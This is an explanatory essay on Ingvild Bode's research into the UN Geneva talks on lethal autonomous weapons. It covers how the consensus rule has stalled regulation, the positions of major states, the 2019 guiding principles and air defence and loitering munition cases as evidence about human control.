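# Ingvild Bode on the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

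## The Geneva expert group and Bode's work on it

Ingvild Bode is a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark who studies how new weapons change the written and unwritten rules of war. Much of her work follows a Group of Governmental Experts that has met at the United Nations in Geneva since 2017 to discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), the official name there for weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Her overall position is that the group has little chance of regulating these weapons while it decides by consensus, because a single state can block a decision. Meanwhile, she argues, armed forces are settling in practice how much control people keep over the use of force. She holds that other states could still make new law without China, Russia or the United States if some of them took the lead outside the present forum. Bode, Hendrik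 Huelss, Anna Nadibaidze, Guangyu Qiao-Franco and Tom Watts set out this shared position at length in *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (2023).

### The convention behind the talks

The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that opened for signature in 1981 and came into force in 1983. In *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Goussac (2025) describe the CCW as a framework treaty. It starts from two general rules of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. These rules prohibit indiscriminate attacks and weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. Five protocols apply them to particular weapons: fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body, mines and booby traps,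 incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and the explosive remnants of war. Member states can add a protocol on a new weapon without changing the rest of the treaty.

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is a weaker precedent for banning autonomous weapons than it looks. People often cite it in the debate because it outlawed a weapon in advance. Landmines, as is more usual, were used for decades before any convention. But a blinding laser is a recognisable device with one effect, whereas autonomy is a way of operating that designers can build into many kinds of weapon. And if Bode is right that armed forces have used autonomous functions for decades, a ban on autonomous weapons would no longer come in advance.

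The CCW has 128 member states, according to Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Egypt and Indonesia, both active in UN disarmament votes, were outside the treaty when Bode (2019) surveyed it in *Norm-making and the Global South*. The members meet every year and hold a larger review conference about every five years. They held review conferences in 2016, 2021 and November 2026, and at the last of these they failed to agree to negotiate a binding ban. They take decisions by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no member objects. States outside the treaty, international organisations and non-governmental organisations may attend the expert group as observers, but they cannot block a decision.

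### From informal meetings to an expert group

Human rights specialists raised the subject before disarmament diplomats did. In 2012 Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic called for a treaty against "fully autonomous weapons". In a report the following year, Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, urged governments to adopt national moratoriums and asked for an international panel of experts. Blanchard and Goussac trace the CCW's involvement to that report and to a suggestion by Brazil and France. Late in 2013 the CCW's member states told their chair to convene an informal meeting "to discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in this area, as quoted in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016.

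At the review conference of December 2016, the members made the talks formal by creating the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Bode and Huelss (2017), writing before the group had met, noted that its first meeting had been postponed twice for budgetary reasons. The meeting took place from 13 to 17 November 2017, and the group has since usually met twice a year for about a week each time. It is "open-ended", which means that any CCW state can take part.

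The group's mandate, which CCW member states decide, sets its task and deadline. Under the 2016 mandate, the group was to explore and agree on possible recommendations. It began with four subjects: how to characterise the weapons, what legal and ethical problems they raise, what they mean militarily, and how people and machines interact in developing and using them. Member states adopt mandates by consensus too, so an objecting state can block a task before the group discusses it.

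The expert group sends a non-binding report to the meeting of member states, which can act on it, renew the group's mandate or do nothing. In a treaty negotiation, by contrast, states have already agreed to produce a treaty, and they argue over a text that will bind those who later join. Bode and colleagues point out that earlier groups of this kind prepared the ground for new international law, but they describe this group's mandate after 2021 as "discussion-based". Later wording of the mandate has brought the group closer to drafting, but the group is still not negotiating a treaty.

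### Autonomous weapons and norms

Bode uses the International Committee of the Red Cross's definition of an autonomous weapon system (AWS), which is a weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, gives the Harpy as an early example. The Harpy is a loitering munition, an uncrewed aircraft that waits over an area, detects a radar and destroys itself in hitting it. People decide to launch the Harpy and choose where to send it, but its sensors can find a radar and trigger the attack with no further human decision.

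This definition does not require artificial intelligence, or even recent technology. In 2017, Bode and Huelss distinguished automated machines, which run through a fixed sequence, from autonomous ones, which respond to what their sensors detect, as a robotic vacuum cleaner does. By that distinction, autonomous weapons already existed. The UK Ministry of Defence had just adopted a much narrower definition, reserving the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction". Britain said it had no armed autonomous aircraft and did not intend to develop any. Bode and Huelss considered this only a weak moratorium, because no operational weapon met the British definition. A narrow definition can also limit which weapons a ban covers.

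Bode's other central term is "norm", a shared understanding of appropriate behaviour. Legal norms are written down, either in binding treaties and protocols or in softer texts such as political declarations and lists of principles. Social norms are mostly implicit, and people seldom discuss them in public. A treaty article that required a person to approve every strike would be a legal norm. If armed forces came to regard ten seconds in front of a screen as long enough for that approval, that would be a social norm. The ten-second figure comes from Bode, who gave it to Ruigrok (2026), in *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, a profile for the European Research Council, as the time that supervisors of air defence systems sometimes have.

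"Appropriate" describes what a group accepts, whether or not the scholar approves. Slavery, Bode told Ruigrok, was once a norm in this sense. The two kinds of norm can also apply to the same idea. States have repeatedly endorsed human control over the use of force in non-binding texts, including the expert group's guiding principles of 2019, so Bode counts the commitment as a soft legal norm. These texts leave open how much control is enough. Bode argues that the answer has been coming from practice, by which she means the repeated, patterned ways armed forces design and use weapons and train people to operate them.

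### Bode's research on the talks

This argument is slightly older than the expert group's first session. Bode taught at the University of Kent from 2015 to 2020, after two years as a research fellow in Tokyo, according to the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS). In October 2017 Bode and Huelss wrote that the debate was preoccupied with how law should govern weapons and neglected how weapons change norms. They attributed this change to "procedural norms", an organisation's standards for doing its work efficiently. Autonomous weapons can offer faster reactions, endurance and precision, so a military that judges equipment by such standards has a reason to adopt them and to move human decisions further from the moment of attack. Procedural norms then tend to override legal and ethical ones. Their evidence was mainly the spread of American drones, so at this stage they were predicting the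 effects of autonomous weapons by analogy. In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018), Bode and Huelss used the argument to criticise their own discipline, where theories of how norms emerge had favoured public deliberation over practice.

Bode moved to the University of Southern Denmark, where she led AutoNorms, a project to test the idea. It ran from August 2020 to July 2025 with about 1.5 million euros from the European Research Council. The project set out to compare China, Japan, Russia and the United States in four settings: the military, international politics, technology with both civilian and military uses, and popular culture. The researchers later added France and India, according to *Transforming Norms Research through Practices*, the project's report on CORDIS, the European Commission's research portal. Bode is now a professor and directs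 the university's Center for War Studies. A further project, HuMach, runs from August 2025 to July 2028 with Danish public funding. Its question is how the interaction of people and machines alters decisions to resort to force, according to the university's announcement of the grant (Jørgensen, 2023).

Bode also advises governments. She served as an expert for the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, which the Dutch government launched in 2023, and wrote her 2025 policy note for it. She speaks at UN meetings and works with the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. She and Watts published an earlier report on air defence jointly with Drone Wars UK, a British non-governmental organisation. She therefore takes part in the debate she studies, which gives her access an outsider would lack.

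Bode's methods depend on her access to the expert group. For the 2019 article she sat in on its sessions of November 2017 and August 2018, read states' published statements and counted who had spoken. Seventy-four member states had made formal contributions to the meetings between 2014 and early 2019, 39 of them from the Global South. The number of contributing states that supported a ban rose from five in 2014 to 18 in 2018. The count measures participation, not influence, and Bode wrote that nobody yet knew whether these states would succeed. The article also used two expert interviews, both from April 2017. The group had not yet met by then, so the interviews provide evidence about the informal meetings but little about the group's conduct.

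During AutoNorms, the team continued to observe UN meetings and talked with diplomats on the sidelines. It was then invited to closed meetings under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Officials speak more freely under this rule, but readers cannot check who said what. The parts of Bode's account that rest on published statements and agreed UN documents are therefore easier to test than those that rest on conversation.

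Weapons are harder to study, because armed forces keep much of the evidence secret and the team could not watch Russian or Chinese exercises. It worked from open sources: manufacturers' brochures and press releases, interviews with company staff, and documentation for similar civilian technology. Bode applied this method to the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition. In March 2021 a UN panel reported that the weapon had attacked retreating forces in Libya without direct human control. Its manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator carries out every mission. Bode compared that reply with the company's earlier advertising, which had promised "both autonomous and manual modes". The comparison gives reason to doubt STM's denial but cannot establish what happened in Libya, and Bode and colleagues say that verification is difficult.

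Accidents leave a fuller public record than routine operations do. The air defence research draws on five accidents, in which three civilian airliners were shot down between 1988 and 2020 and forces twice hit their own side during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These failures can show how control breaks down, but not how often it holds. A similar doubt applies to Bode's work on decision support systems, software that helps staff choose targets. Most public reporting concerns an American programme and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. Bode treats these cases as representative because they show diverse uses, but that inference is generous, since they are the cases journalists have been able to report.

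### Findings and recommendations

Bode's descriptive claims are her firmest, and a reader can accept them without accepting the others. Operators of air defence systems often have only seconds to decide, and most loitering munitions appear to have a latent ability to attack without human approval. Bode and colleagues judge the quality of human control by three conditions from human factors research: operators must understand how the system reaches its outputs, understand the situation around them, and be able to question what the machine proposes. By that standard, they find control "diminished".

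Bode then interprets this practice to mean that states have come to regard diminished control as appropriate. Social norms are unspoken, so she has to infer them largely from behaviour, but an army may put up with a practice that it does not think right. Public statements give the inference some support. *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity* (Bode 2023) compares practice with the debate in the expert group and finds that participants ignored existing systems, set them apart from the subject under discussion or acknowledged them positively, but did not scrutinise them. Public approval is good evidence of a norm, but silence is weaker evidence because a delegation may have tactical reasons for saying nothing.

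Her recommendations also rest on the judgement that governments should choose the standard of control deliberately rather than let it develop by habit. The 2025 note asks them to specify what the people in control are there to do, such as catch errors, stop an attack in an emergency or answer for the result. It also asks militaries to examine where working with AI strengthens human judgement and where it weakens it. They could do all of this without a treaty. The 2023 article goes further and argues that new legal norms are necessary, and Bode told Ruigrok that she still hopes for binding international law. A government that considers its existing air defence systems a model of good practice could accept much of her description of how they work and still see no need for new law.

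## How the consensus rule stalls the talks

Under the consensus rule, a single government that sees no need for new law can stop the expert group from recommending any, however many members want it. It can object when member states set the group's mandate, when the group adopts its agenda and when the group adopts its report. States have objected at all three stages since 2017, and the wording of the mandates reflects the compromises they obtained.

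### The mandates from 2017 to 2023

Under its first mandate, the group was to agree on recommendations about "options", so a state could reject every option without breaching the mandate. In 2019 the members widened the task. Bruun, in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter of the Stockholm institute's 2022 yearbook, summarises the addition as considering, clarifying and possibly further developing aspects of the "normative and operational framework". The phrase covers both the rules on these weapons and how armed forces apply them, and it leaves open whether the rules need to change. Because the group worked by consensus, a state could help clarify existing law while blocking any attempt to develop it. Bruun reports that the group has disagreed from the start about whether existing law is enough.

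The 2019 mandate ran out in 2021, and the group met for 20 days that year, more than in any previous year. Its chair, the Belgian ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, proposed a political declaration on the points already agreed and a new mandate to work towards an "instrument" regulating the weapons. India, Turkey and the United States called the draft declaration premature. The United States also objected that the word "instrument" suggested that it would be binding. Russia rejected the whole plan and wanted to renew the 2019 mandate unchanged.

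At its last meeting the group agreed on only a few paragraphs, one of which recorded that members had considered various proposals but that "no consensus was reached". The chair's draft became a "Chairperson's summary", which carries less weight than an agreed text. Informal consultations then produced a compromise mandate, which the review conference adopted that December. Under this mandate, the group was to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". The word "instrument" had been removed, and the group received ten meeting days for 2022, although most delegations had wanted 15 or 20. Sixteen states, including Germany, Brazil and South Africa, issued a joint statement asking governments to use a veto "responsibly and seldom".

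In 2022 the objections were about procedure. The new mandate required the group to conduct all its work by consensus, so a dispute about how to meet could hold up the discussion of weapons. According to the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022), the group held its meetings of 9 to 11 March informally and did not adopt an agenda until 25 July. It discussed the proposals in formal session on 25 and 26 July and spent the rest of that week on its report. The official record gives no reason for the delay. Bode and colleagues, who observed the group, attribute it partly to the Russian delegation's procedural demands.

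Delegations had submitted ten working papers, including a complete draft protocol from 11 states. In its agreed conclusions, the group listed the options that delegations had raised, from a binding instrument to no further legal measures, but chose none of them. The main change it recommended to its mandate was to "intensify" its consideration of proposals.

Late in 2023 the members gave the group its most specific task so far: to formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The United States had resisted the word "instrument" two years earlier, and the added qualification met its objection. The elements could end up in a treaty, a political declaration or a guide to good practice. A state opposed to a treaty could therefore help to draft the chair's rolling text for years and then refuse to make it binding.

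In early 2023, before the members adopted this mandate, Bode and colleagues described the talks as stalled. The group has since moved from discussing options to drafting text, but at each step the objecting states accepted more work on condition that the result remained open.

### China

Bode and colleagues compare China, Russia and the United States because all three are among the largest developers of autonomous weapons. They find all three sceptical of regulation, for different reasons.

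China has said it supports an international agreement not to develop fully autonomous weapons. It considers existing law too weak and doubts that states can rely on the legal reviews they are supposed to carry out on their own new weapons. It has cited the protocol on blinding lasers as a model. Its main worry is that technologically advanced states might use such weapons to "start a war or pursue hegemony", as its foreign ministry warned in a 2021 position paper. Bode and colleagues connect this worry with China's view of American military power, which a ban could help restrain.

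The difficulty lies in what China would ban. Its 2018 paper to the expert group set out five essential features of LAWS:

- a payload sufficient to kill
- no human intervention or control during the entire task
- no way of stopping the weapon once it has started
- indiscriminate effects, meaning that it kills and maims whatever the conditions, scenario or target
- "evolution", meaning that it learns from its surroundings and extends its own functions beyond human expectations.

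If a weapon must have all five characteristics to meet the definition, very few will. An abort button for the operator is enough to exclude a weapon. The Harpy, which attacks radars and does not learn new functions in flight, would fall outside the definition for at least two reasons. Humanitarian law already prohibits indiscriminate weapons, so a ban based on this definition would add little.

Hoppenbrouwers (2024), in *The Global South and Autonomous Weapons Controls*, sees a tactical advantage in this position because China can side with smaller states in public while avoiding an effective ban. Bode and colleagues saw little urgency in the Chinese delegation's conduct, which is consistent with that reading. But they also treat China's fear of more advanced adversaries as genuine, and China could want limits on those adversaries without accepting any itself.

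China has not been a prominent objector in the most recent disputes. In *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, the Reuters reporter Le Poidevin (2026) named Russia, India and Turkey, but not China, as supporters of the American preference for guidelines over a treaty. China has less reason than Russia to oppose opening negotiations, because it could argue for its narrow definition once they began.

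### Russia

Russia says that humanitarian law applies to every weapon, including autonomous ones, and is "sufficient". Russian delegates have called a debate on new rules premature, arguing that the weapons have no agreed definition and belong to the future. They accept that people should keep control, but want each state to choose the "specific forms and methods". They also object to sorting weapons into good and bad on political grounds. Bruun notes that in 2021 Russia was willing to consider a non-binding manual or a compendium of existing law.

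Bode and colleagues find it contradictory that Russian delegates wanted to keep existing systems out of the discussion, yet cited experience with those systems as proof that autonomy makes weapons more precise. Bode and colleagues add that Russian strikes on civilian areas of Ukraine, which Moscow had described as high-precision attacks on military targets, discredited the humanitarian part of the argument.

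Russia calls the CCW "an optimal forum" because it balances humanitarian concerns against national security. Bode and colleagues infer that Russia values consensus as a way to block proposals and would stay out of any forum without the consensus rule. Russia's conduct in 2026 supports this inference. In November, a dispute over the rights of observers disrupted the start of the review conference, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Procedural disputes had similarly disrupted the 2022 sessions. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused later that week to accept the word "negotiate" in the final text. Løvold, who publishes through Lex International, a group that campaigns for stronger international law, also reports hearing that the head of the Russian delegation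 claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

### The United States

The United States makes a more positive case for the weapons themselves. Its delegations have argued that autonomy can make attacks more accurate, spare civilians and help commanders carry out their intentions, and that states should therefore encourage such innovation rather than "stigmatize or ban" it. The United States was also one of the first states to adopt a policy on autonomous weapons, a 2012 Pentagon directive under which the people who command or operate such weapons must apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. In 2018 American delegates explained that the term was deliberately flexible, because no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation.

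That argument has some force, because a ship's gun that shoots down missiles at sea and a drone that searches a town for vehicles pose different risks, and one fixed rule might suit neither. But a standard that varies with context is hard for outsiders to check, and Bode and colleagues see it as a way for the United States to shape the international debate without restricting its own weapons programmes. They write that American delegates were fairly open to examining the risks of autonomous weapons in the early meetings, but put more stress on the benefits as competition with China and Russia came to dominate defence planning.

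The United States opposed a treaty but was at first open to other kinds of agreement. In 2021 it promoted a code of conduct, and in 2022 it joined Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea in proposing a set of principles and good practices. By September 2026 its position had hardened, a senior diplomat told Le Poidevin, and it had formally approached at least six governments for support on the draft text. One diplomat saw these approaches as a sign that Washington was trying to reach consensus. In November the United States still largely favoured leaving controls to individual states, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which relays reporting by the *Guardian*.

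The Americans and Russians also cut passages from the group's draft on the last day of its September session. In *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a dispatch by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, 谭 (2026) summarises a *Washington Post* investigation of the cuts. The two delegations removed requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably, that users take ethics into account and that a person review targets chosen by AI before a strike. Several provisions in the 2023 version of the Pentagon's own directive resemble the deleted passages. The Pentagon was revising that directive at the time on President Trump's orders and had not published a new version by late September. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether the United States objected to the safeguards themselves or only to accepting them in an international text.

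### The Global South as a maker of norms

Bode's 2019 article concerns the states on the other side of the dispute. Bode argued that Southern states were making norms themselves at the Geneva talks, whereas scholars of norms had usually treated Western democracies as the makers of international rules and the Global South as their recipient. By early 2019, 39 of the CCW's 72 Southern members (about 54 per cent) had contributed formally, compared with 35 Northern members (66 per cent). The South was catching up, with twice as many of its states contributing in 2018 as in 2014. More of the states that supported a ban were also taking part. There were 28 of these, all Southern except Austria and the Holy See.

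Bode identified two strategies, and small Western states had used both in earlier campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions. One was to use the forum, where a state with little military weight can still speak, submit papers and join others in a common position. In November 2017 the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of some 120 states mostly from the Global South, jointly called for a negotiating mandate and a preventive ban. The African Group followed in April 2018 with a statement calling it "inhumane" to let machines decide who lives or dies.

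The other strategy was to work with campaigners, above all the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Non-governmental organisations contributed ideas that small foreign ministries could build on. One such organisation, Article 36, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control", which states such as Brazil and Costa Rica then proposed as a basis for new law. Bode's measures of success included a treaty, wider support for that idea, and its adoption in national military doctrine. Governments can still change their own doctrines if a veto in Geneva prevents a CCW treaty.

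Later research suggests the Global South is much less united. Hoppenbrouwers found that a state's security situation predicts its position better than membership in the Global South does. India considers existing law adequate. Turkey, which produces the Kargu-2, opposes new law. Pakistan supports legal restrictions but is also funding military AI, partly to keep up with India. When the UN General Assembly voted in 2023 on a resolution urging action, most of the states that opposed it or abstained were Southern. Hoppenbrouwers concludes that these divisions reduce the pressure on the expert group.

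Bode never claimed that the South was unanimous, and only a minority of its members, 18 states, supported a ban in 2018. Her evidence of increasing coordination is easier to challenge because it relies on joint statements. For *Strained missions* (2024), Bhila interviewed ten Geneva diplomats from small Southern states in 2023. One explained that whichever state chairs the Non-Aligned Movement or the African Group writes the statement, largely by reusing earlier ones. Another said that the Non-Aligned members had no common position on disarmament. A joint statement may therefore show only that no member cared enough to object.

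Bhila also shows how hard the forum is for small states to use. Each of the ten had one diplomat in Geneva for all disarmament matters. One diplomat recalled that a delegate from a weapons-producing country asked which paragraph of the report they were covering, assuming that every delegation divided the text among its experts. Some governments kept quiet on autonomous weapons in return for support on trade or development. Readers cannot check these accounts against the states' records because the interviews were anonymous. But the accounts fit the events of September 2026, when the American and Russian delegations each brought about ten lawyers to the final session and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

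Even so, some small states have had more influence than their small staffs would suggest. One diplomat Bhila interviewed pointed to the one-woman Palestinian delegation, whose arguments the Americans took seriously. Six states, including Costa Rica, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, formed a working group in 2021 to develop detailed legal proposals. It had 13 members by the end of that year and 15 by January 2024. This group fits Bode's argument better than the large blocs do, because its members joined for a shared position on these weapons.

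### The case for consensus

Rules on a weapon achieve most when the states that build it accept them. Bhila points out that the CCW's text calls for wide membership, "especially the militarily significant states". Consensus helps keep those states in the talks because none of them risks being outvoted on its own security. Bhila also argues that consensus obliges delegations to work through the substance, whereas under majority voting a government can vote on a text it had no part in writing. He considers the results of consensus more effective. The rule does not always prevent new law. CCW members adopted the ban on blinding lasers by consensus.

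Bode and colleagues argue that the United States and Russia treat the consensus rule as a "de facto veto power" in the talks on autonomous weapons. Their view is supported by the number of states that want binding law. By the middle of the November 2026 conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* had counted almost a hundred. The figure comes from campaigners, but the joint protest of 2021 shows that governments with little else in common shared the frustration. Any member may block a decision, but the rule is unequal in practice. Bhila observes that Russia and the United States can use it this way without political consequences, while a diplomat from a small state takes a serious risk by acting without approval from home.

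The veto explains only part of the delay. States that support a treaty can still disagree about its contents, and some of the disputes in 2021 cut across the usual camps. When the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed that autonomous weapons should never target people, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland questioned whether its proposed limits were legally workable. Liu and Harjani of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, attended the March 2026 session and saw a division between states that export arms and states that only buy them. The exporters worried that the group's work might hamper innovation. A majority vote could have started negotiations years ago, but states would still have had to deal with these disagreements.

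The value of consensus also depends on how the powerful states would treat rules they had accepted. Bode and colleagues doubt that Russia would keep to a treaty even if it joined, given its record in Ukraine. If they are right, concessions made to keep Russia on board achieve very little. The case for consensus is stronger with the United States, which has had its own policy on these weapons since 2012 and might follow rules it had helped to write. China could agree to negotiate a ban and later use the consensus rule to block any definition broader than its own five features.

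## What the 2019 guiding principles leave to military practice

The expert group reached its most substantial agreement before the disputes of 2021. It agreed on ten guiding principles in 2018 and added another, on human-machine interaction, in 2019. The CCW's member states adopted the full list that November. In summary:

- (a) International humanitarian law "continues to apply fully" to all weapons, including LAWS.
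- (b) "Human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained", because accountability cannot pass to a machine.
- (c) Human-machine interaction should ensure that any use of the weapons complies with international law. Its "quality and extent" depend on factors such as the operational context and the weapon's capabilities.
- (d) States must ensure accountability, in part by keeping the weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control.
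- (e) States that study, develop or acquire a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use.
- (f) They should also consider physical security, hacking, proliferation and the risk that terrorists obtain the weapon.
- (g) Risk assessment should be part of design, testing and deployment.
- (h) States should consider how the technology could help them comply with humanitarian law.
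- (i) Policymakers should not treat the technology as if it were human.
- (j) Policy measures should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology.
- (k) The CCW is an appropriate framework for the subject, because it seeks a balance between military necessity and humanitarian considerations.

The principles are not binding. A state that disregards one breaks the law only where the principle repeats an existing obligation, as several do. Principle (a) is an example, and the Lieber Institute's *Holding Autonomy to Account* (2021) noted that CCW states agree on it even though they have not agreed on a ban. Supporters of a ban found the list weak because it mostly repeats duties states already had and prohibits no weapon. They could also object that (h) and (j) protect the technology, while (k) keeps the subject in a forum where any member can block a treaty.

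The principles also set no minimum for human control. Under principle (c), human-machine interaction can take various forms and occur at various stages of a weapon's life. A government could therefore argue that careful design and testing are enough, even if nobody can stop an attack once it has begun. Delegations saw this gap, and a 2021 CCW GGE working paper proposed a framework that would build on the 11 principles "while elaborating further on the issue of human-machine interaction".

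Bode gives the principles more credit than their critics do. In the 2025 policy note, she cites them, along with two texts from 2023, an international call to action on military AI and an American political declaration, as evidence that states now explicitly accept human control. She argues that this soft legal norm also has a basis in hard law, because the rules on accountability already presuppose that people make the decisions. Grouping the three texts together is somewhat generous, because the American declaration commits "senior officials" to overseeing how armed forces develop and deploy AI, which they could do without reviewing individual strikes.

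### How practice sets the standard

In Bode's theory, armed forces have been unintentionally settling how much human control is enough. Engineers first give a weapon's computer a task that people perform too slowly, such as ranking incoming missiles by urgency. The operator, who used to find and choose the targets, now watches the computer do it and intervenes if something looks wrong. Each upgrade shifts a little more of the work to the computer, and none looks like a decision to give up control. Crews train on the new version and other states buy it. Eventually it becomes normal for a person to supervise such a weapon with only a few seconds to object.

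The phrase "human control" can describe very different roles. Bode and Huelss cite a five-level scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At one end, people deliberate about a specific target before starting an attack. At other levels, they choose from a list of targets that a program suggests, or the program selects the target and gives them a limited time to veto it. A government that relies on the veto can still truthfully say that a person is involved.

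In her 2023 article on practice and public debate, Bode distinguishes "normality", meaning what repetition makes ordinary, from "normativity", meaning what people think ought to happen. She argues that practices outside public view shape both, though habit alone is weak evidence of approval.

The process does not change the law directly. Customary international law arises from a general practice that states accept as law. In *Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices*, Bode (2023) explains that the practices she studies do not meet that test because they are not uniform and states do not consistently claim a legal rule behind them. She argues that they matter because the law on the use of force leaves room for interpretation, and habits influence how officials interpret it. Bode and Huelss warned in 2018 that such standards might make new binding rules harder to agree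 on. They developed the argument further in their 2022 book, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*.

### Air defence systems

Air defence offers the longest record of this process. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued 28 systems that at least 60 states have operated. Many of the short-range naval systems date from around 1980, when navies worried that existing defences reacted too slowly to missiles flying low over the sea. These naval systems include the American Phalanx, the French Crotale and the Russian AK-630M.

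In a typical system, a radar detects an object and measures its speed and path. A command module compares these with stored profiles, classifies the object as a threat or not and, if there are several threats, ranks them for engagement. A launcher then fires. In manual mode the operator authorises each launch, which specialists call being "in the loop". In automatic mode the operator switches the system on and it fires within its programmed limits unless someone aborts the attack, which is called being "on the loop". Five of the short-range systems, including the Crotale, take about six seconds from detection to firing in automatic mode, according to published sources. The larger Russian S-400 reportedly takes nine or ten seconds and can engage 36 targets at once.

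Bode and Watts identify three problems for the operator. The first is maintaining situational awareness, the ability to perceive what is happening, understand it and anticipate what comes next. A supervisor may have almost nothing to do for hours and then far too much, and people are bad at staying alert under those conditions. The second is complexity, which makes the first problem worse. The American Patriot system runs on more than 3.5 million lines of code, and its operators may have no workable idea of how it classifies a target. The third is time. Even an operator who understands both the system and the situation may not have enough of it to question the machine's recommendation.

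The clearest failures happened during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, when Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and, about a week later, a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. These were two of only 11 Patriot engagements in the campaign. The Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the aircraft did not answer an electronic query meant to identify friendly forces. British investigators found that the classification criteria covered missiles from around the world instead of just those Iraq was known to have. The US Army knew about classification errors before the war but treated them as a software problem that a technical fix would soon solve.

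The crew had about a minute to decide on the Tornado, much longer than the few seconds usual in automatic mode, but they were poorly prepared to use it. According to the British defence ministry, their training had taught them "to trust the Patriot system". The officer who made the decision was a 22-year-old lieutenant fresh from training. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, found that the army had grown so confident in automatic mode that it reduced its crews' training and experience. Bode and Watts rely heavily on his work, which supports their claim that automation can make operators' jobs harder while leaving them less prepared.

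The oldest case is less straightforward. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz, shot down Iran Air flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Its Aegis combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew told their captain that it was descending. Bode and Watts attribute the misreading partly to the way Aegis displayed information. The system had automatically changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. Four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar, the captain decided to fire. The captain of a nearby frigate without Aegis had the same radar data and held fire.

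Bode and Watts argue that the division of work between the machine and the people using it caused the failure, though a defender of automation could point out that only the people made a mistake. The track numbers support Bode and Watts's view, but the stress of the gun battle and newly loosened rules of engagement also mattered.

Less is known about the other two airliners. In 2014 a Buk missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people. The launcher was apparently operating without the command vehicle and large radar that normally support it, and how much control its crew had is uncertain. In January 2020 an Iranian Tor-M1 shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 near Tehran, killing 176. The operator had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data and tried without success to reach a superior. Iran said the crew had mistaken the aircraft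 for a cruise missile. Bode and Watts infer that the system was in manual mode, because airliners and cruise missiles fly so differently that the software would probably not have confused them. Poor information and training could explain much of both disasters, with or without autonomous functions, so the argument rests mainly on the two Patriot cases.

The military response to these accidents also complicates the claim that a reduced human role has become acceptable. The US Navy spent seven years on research after 1988 and redesigned parts of the Aegis displays. After 2003, Patriot crews needed specific authorisation from the air force before firing. These steps show that the organisations considered the outcome unacceptable. Yet neither service reconsidered the automation itself, and upgrades continued. Bode and Watts take this as tacit acceptance of the compromised operator, but it is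 stronger evidence that the services accepted the design and tried to correct the operator's part in it.

Bode and Watts acknowledge the catalogue's limits and describe its entries as indicative. Manufacturers may overstate what they sell, defence ministries seldom publicise failed tests, and "autonomous" in a brochure can mean only that a unit works without the rest of its network. The most serious gap for the theory is the lack of information about rules of engagement, which armed forces rarely disclose and often change. Bode's argument depends on what crews do, but a brochure can show only that an automatic mode exists, not how often crews use it.

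### Loitering munitions and the Kargu-2

The gap between capability and use is wider for loitering munitions, which at least 15 militaries operate. Most manufacturers describe them as weapons with a person in or on the loop, while hinting that they could attack without one. Loitering munitions also make it harder to know in advance where force will be used. The anti-personnel models that Bode and Watts examined can stay in the air for 15 minutes to six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. An operator may launch one without knowing its precise target, and the scene below can change before it strikes.

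The dispute over the Kargu-2, which the UN panel said had attacked autonomously in Libya in March 2020, concerns this latent ability. The manufacturer had advertised image processing and deep learning before the panel's report, and one trade article mentioned facial recognition. If the company is right that an operator carries out every mission, the ability existed but Libyan forces did not use it.

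Bode predicts that a party to a war will eventually use an ability it has. The Libyan evidence is too uncertain to confirm this, but the Patriot missile system gives it some support. The US Army used the system's automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War, and the publicised success encouraged its use again in 2003, although a congressional inquiry later found that the system had downed fewer than 9 per cent of the Scud missiles launched.

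### Existing weapons in the Geneva debate

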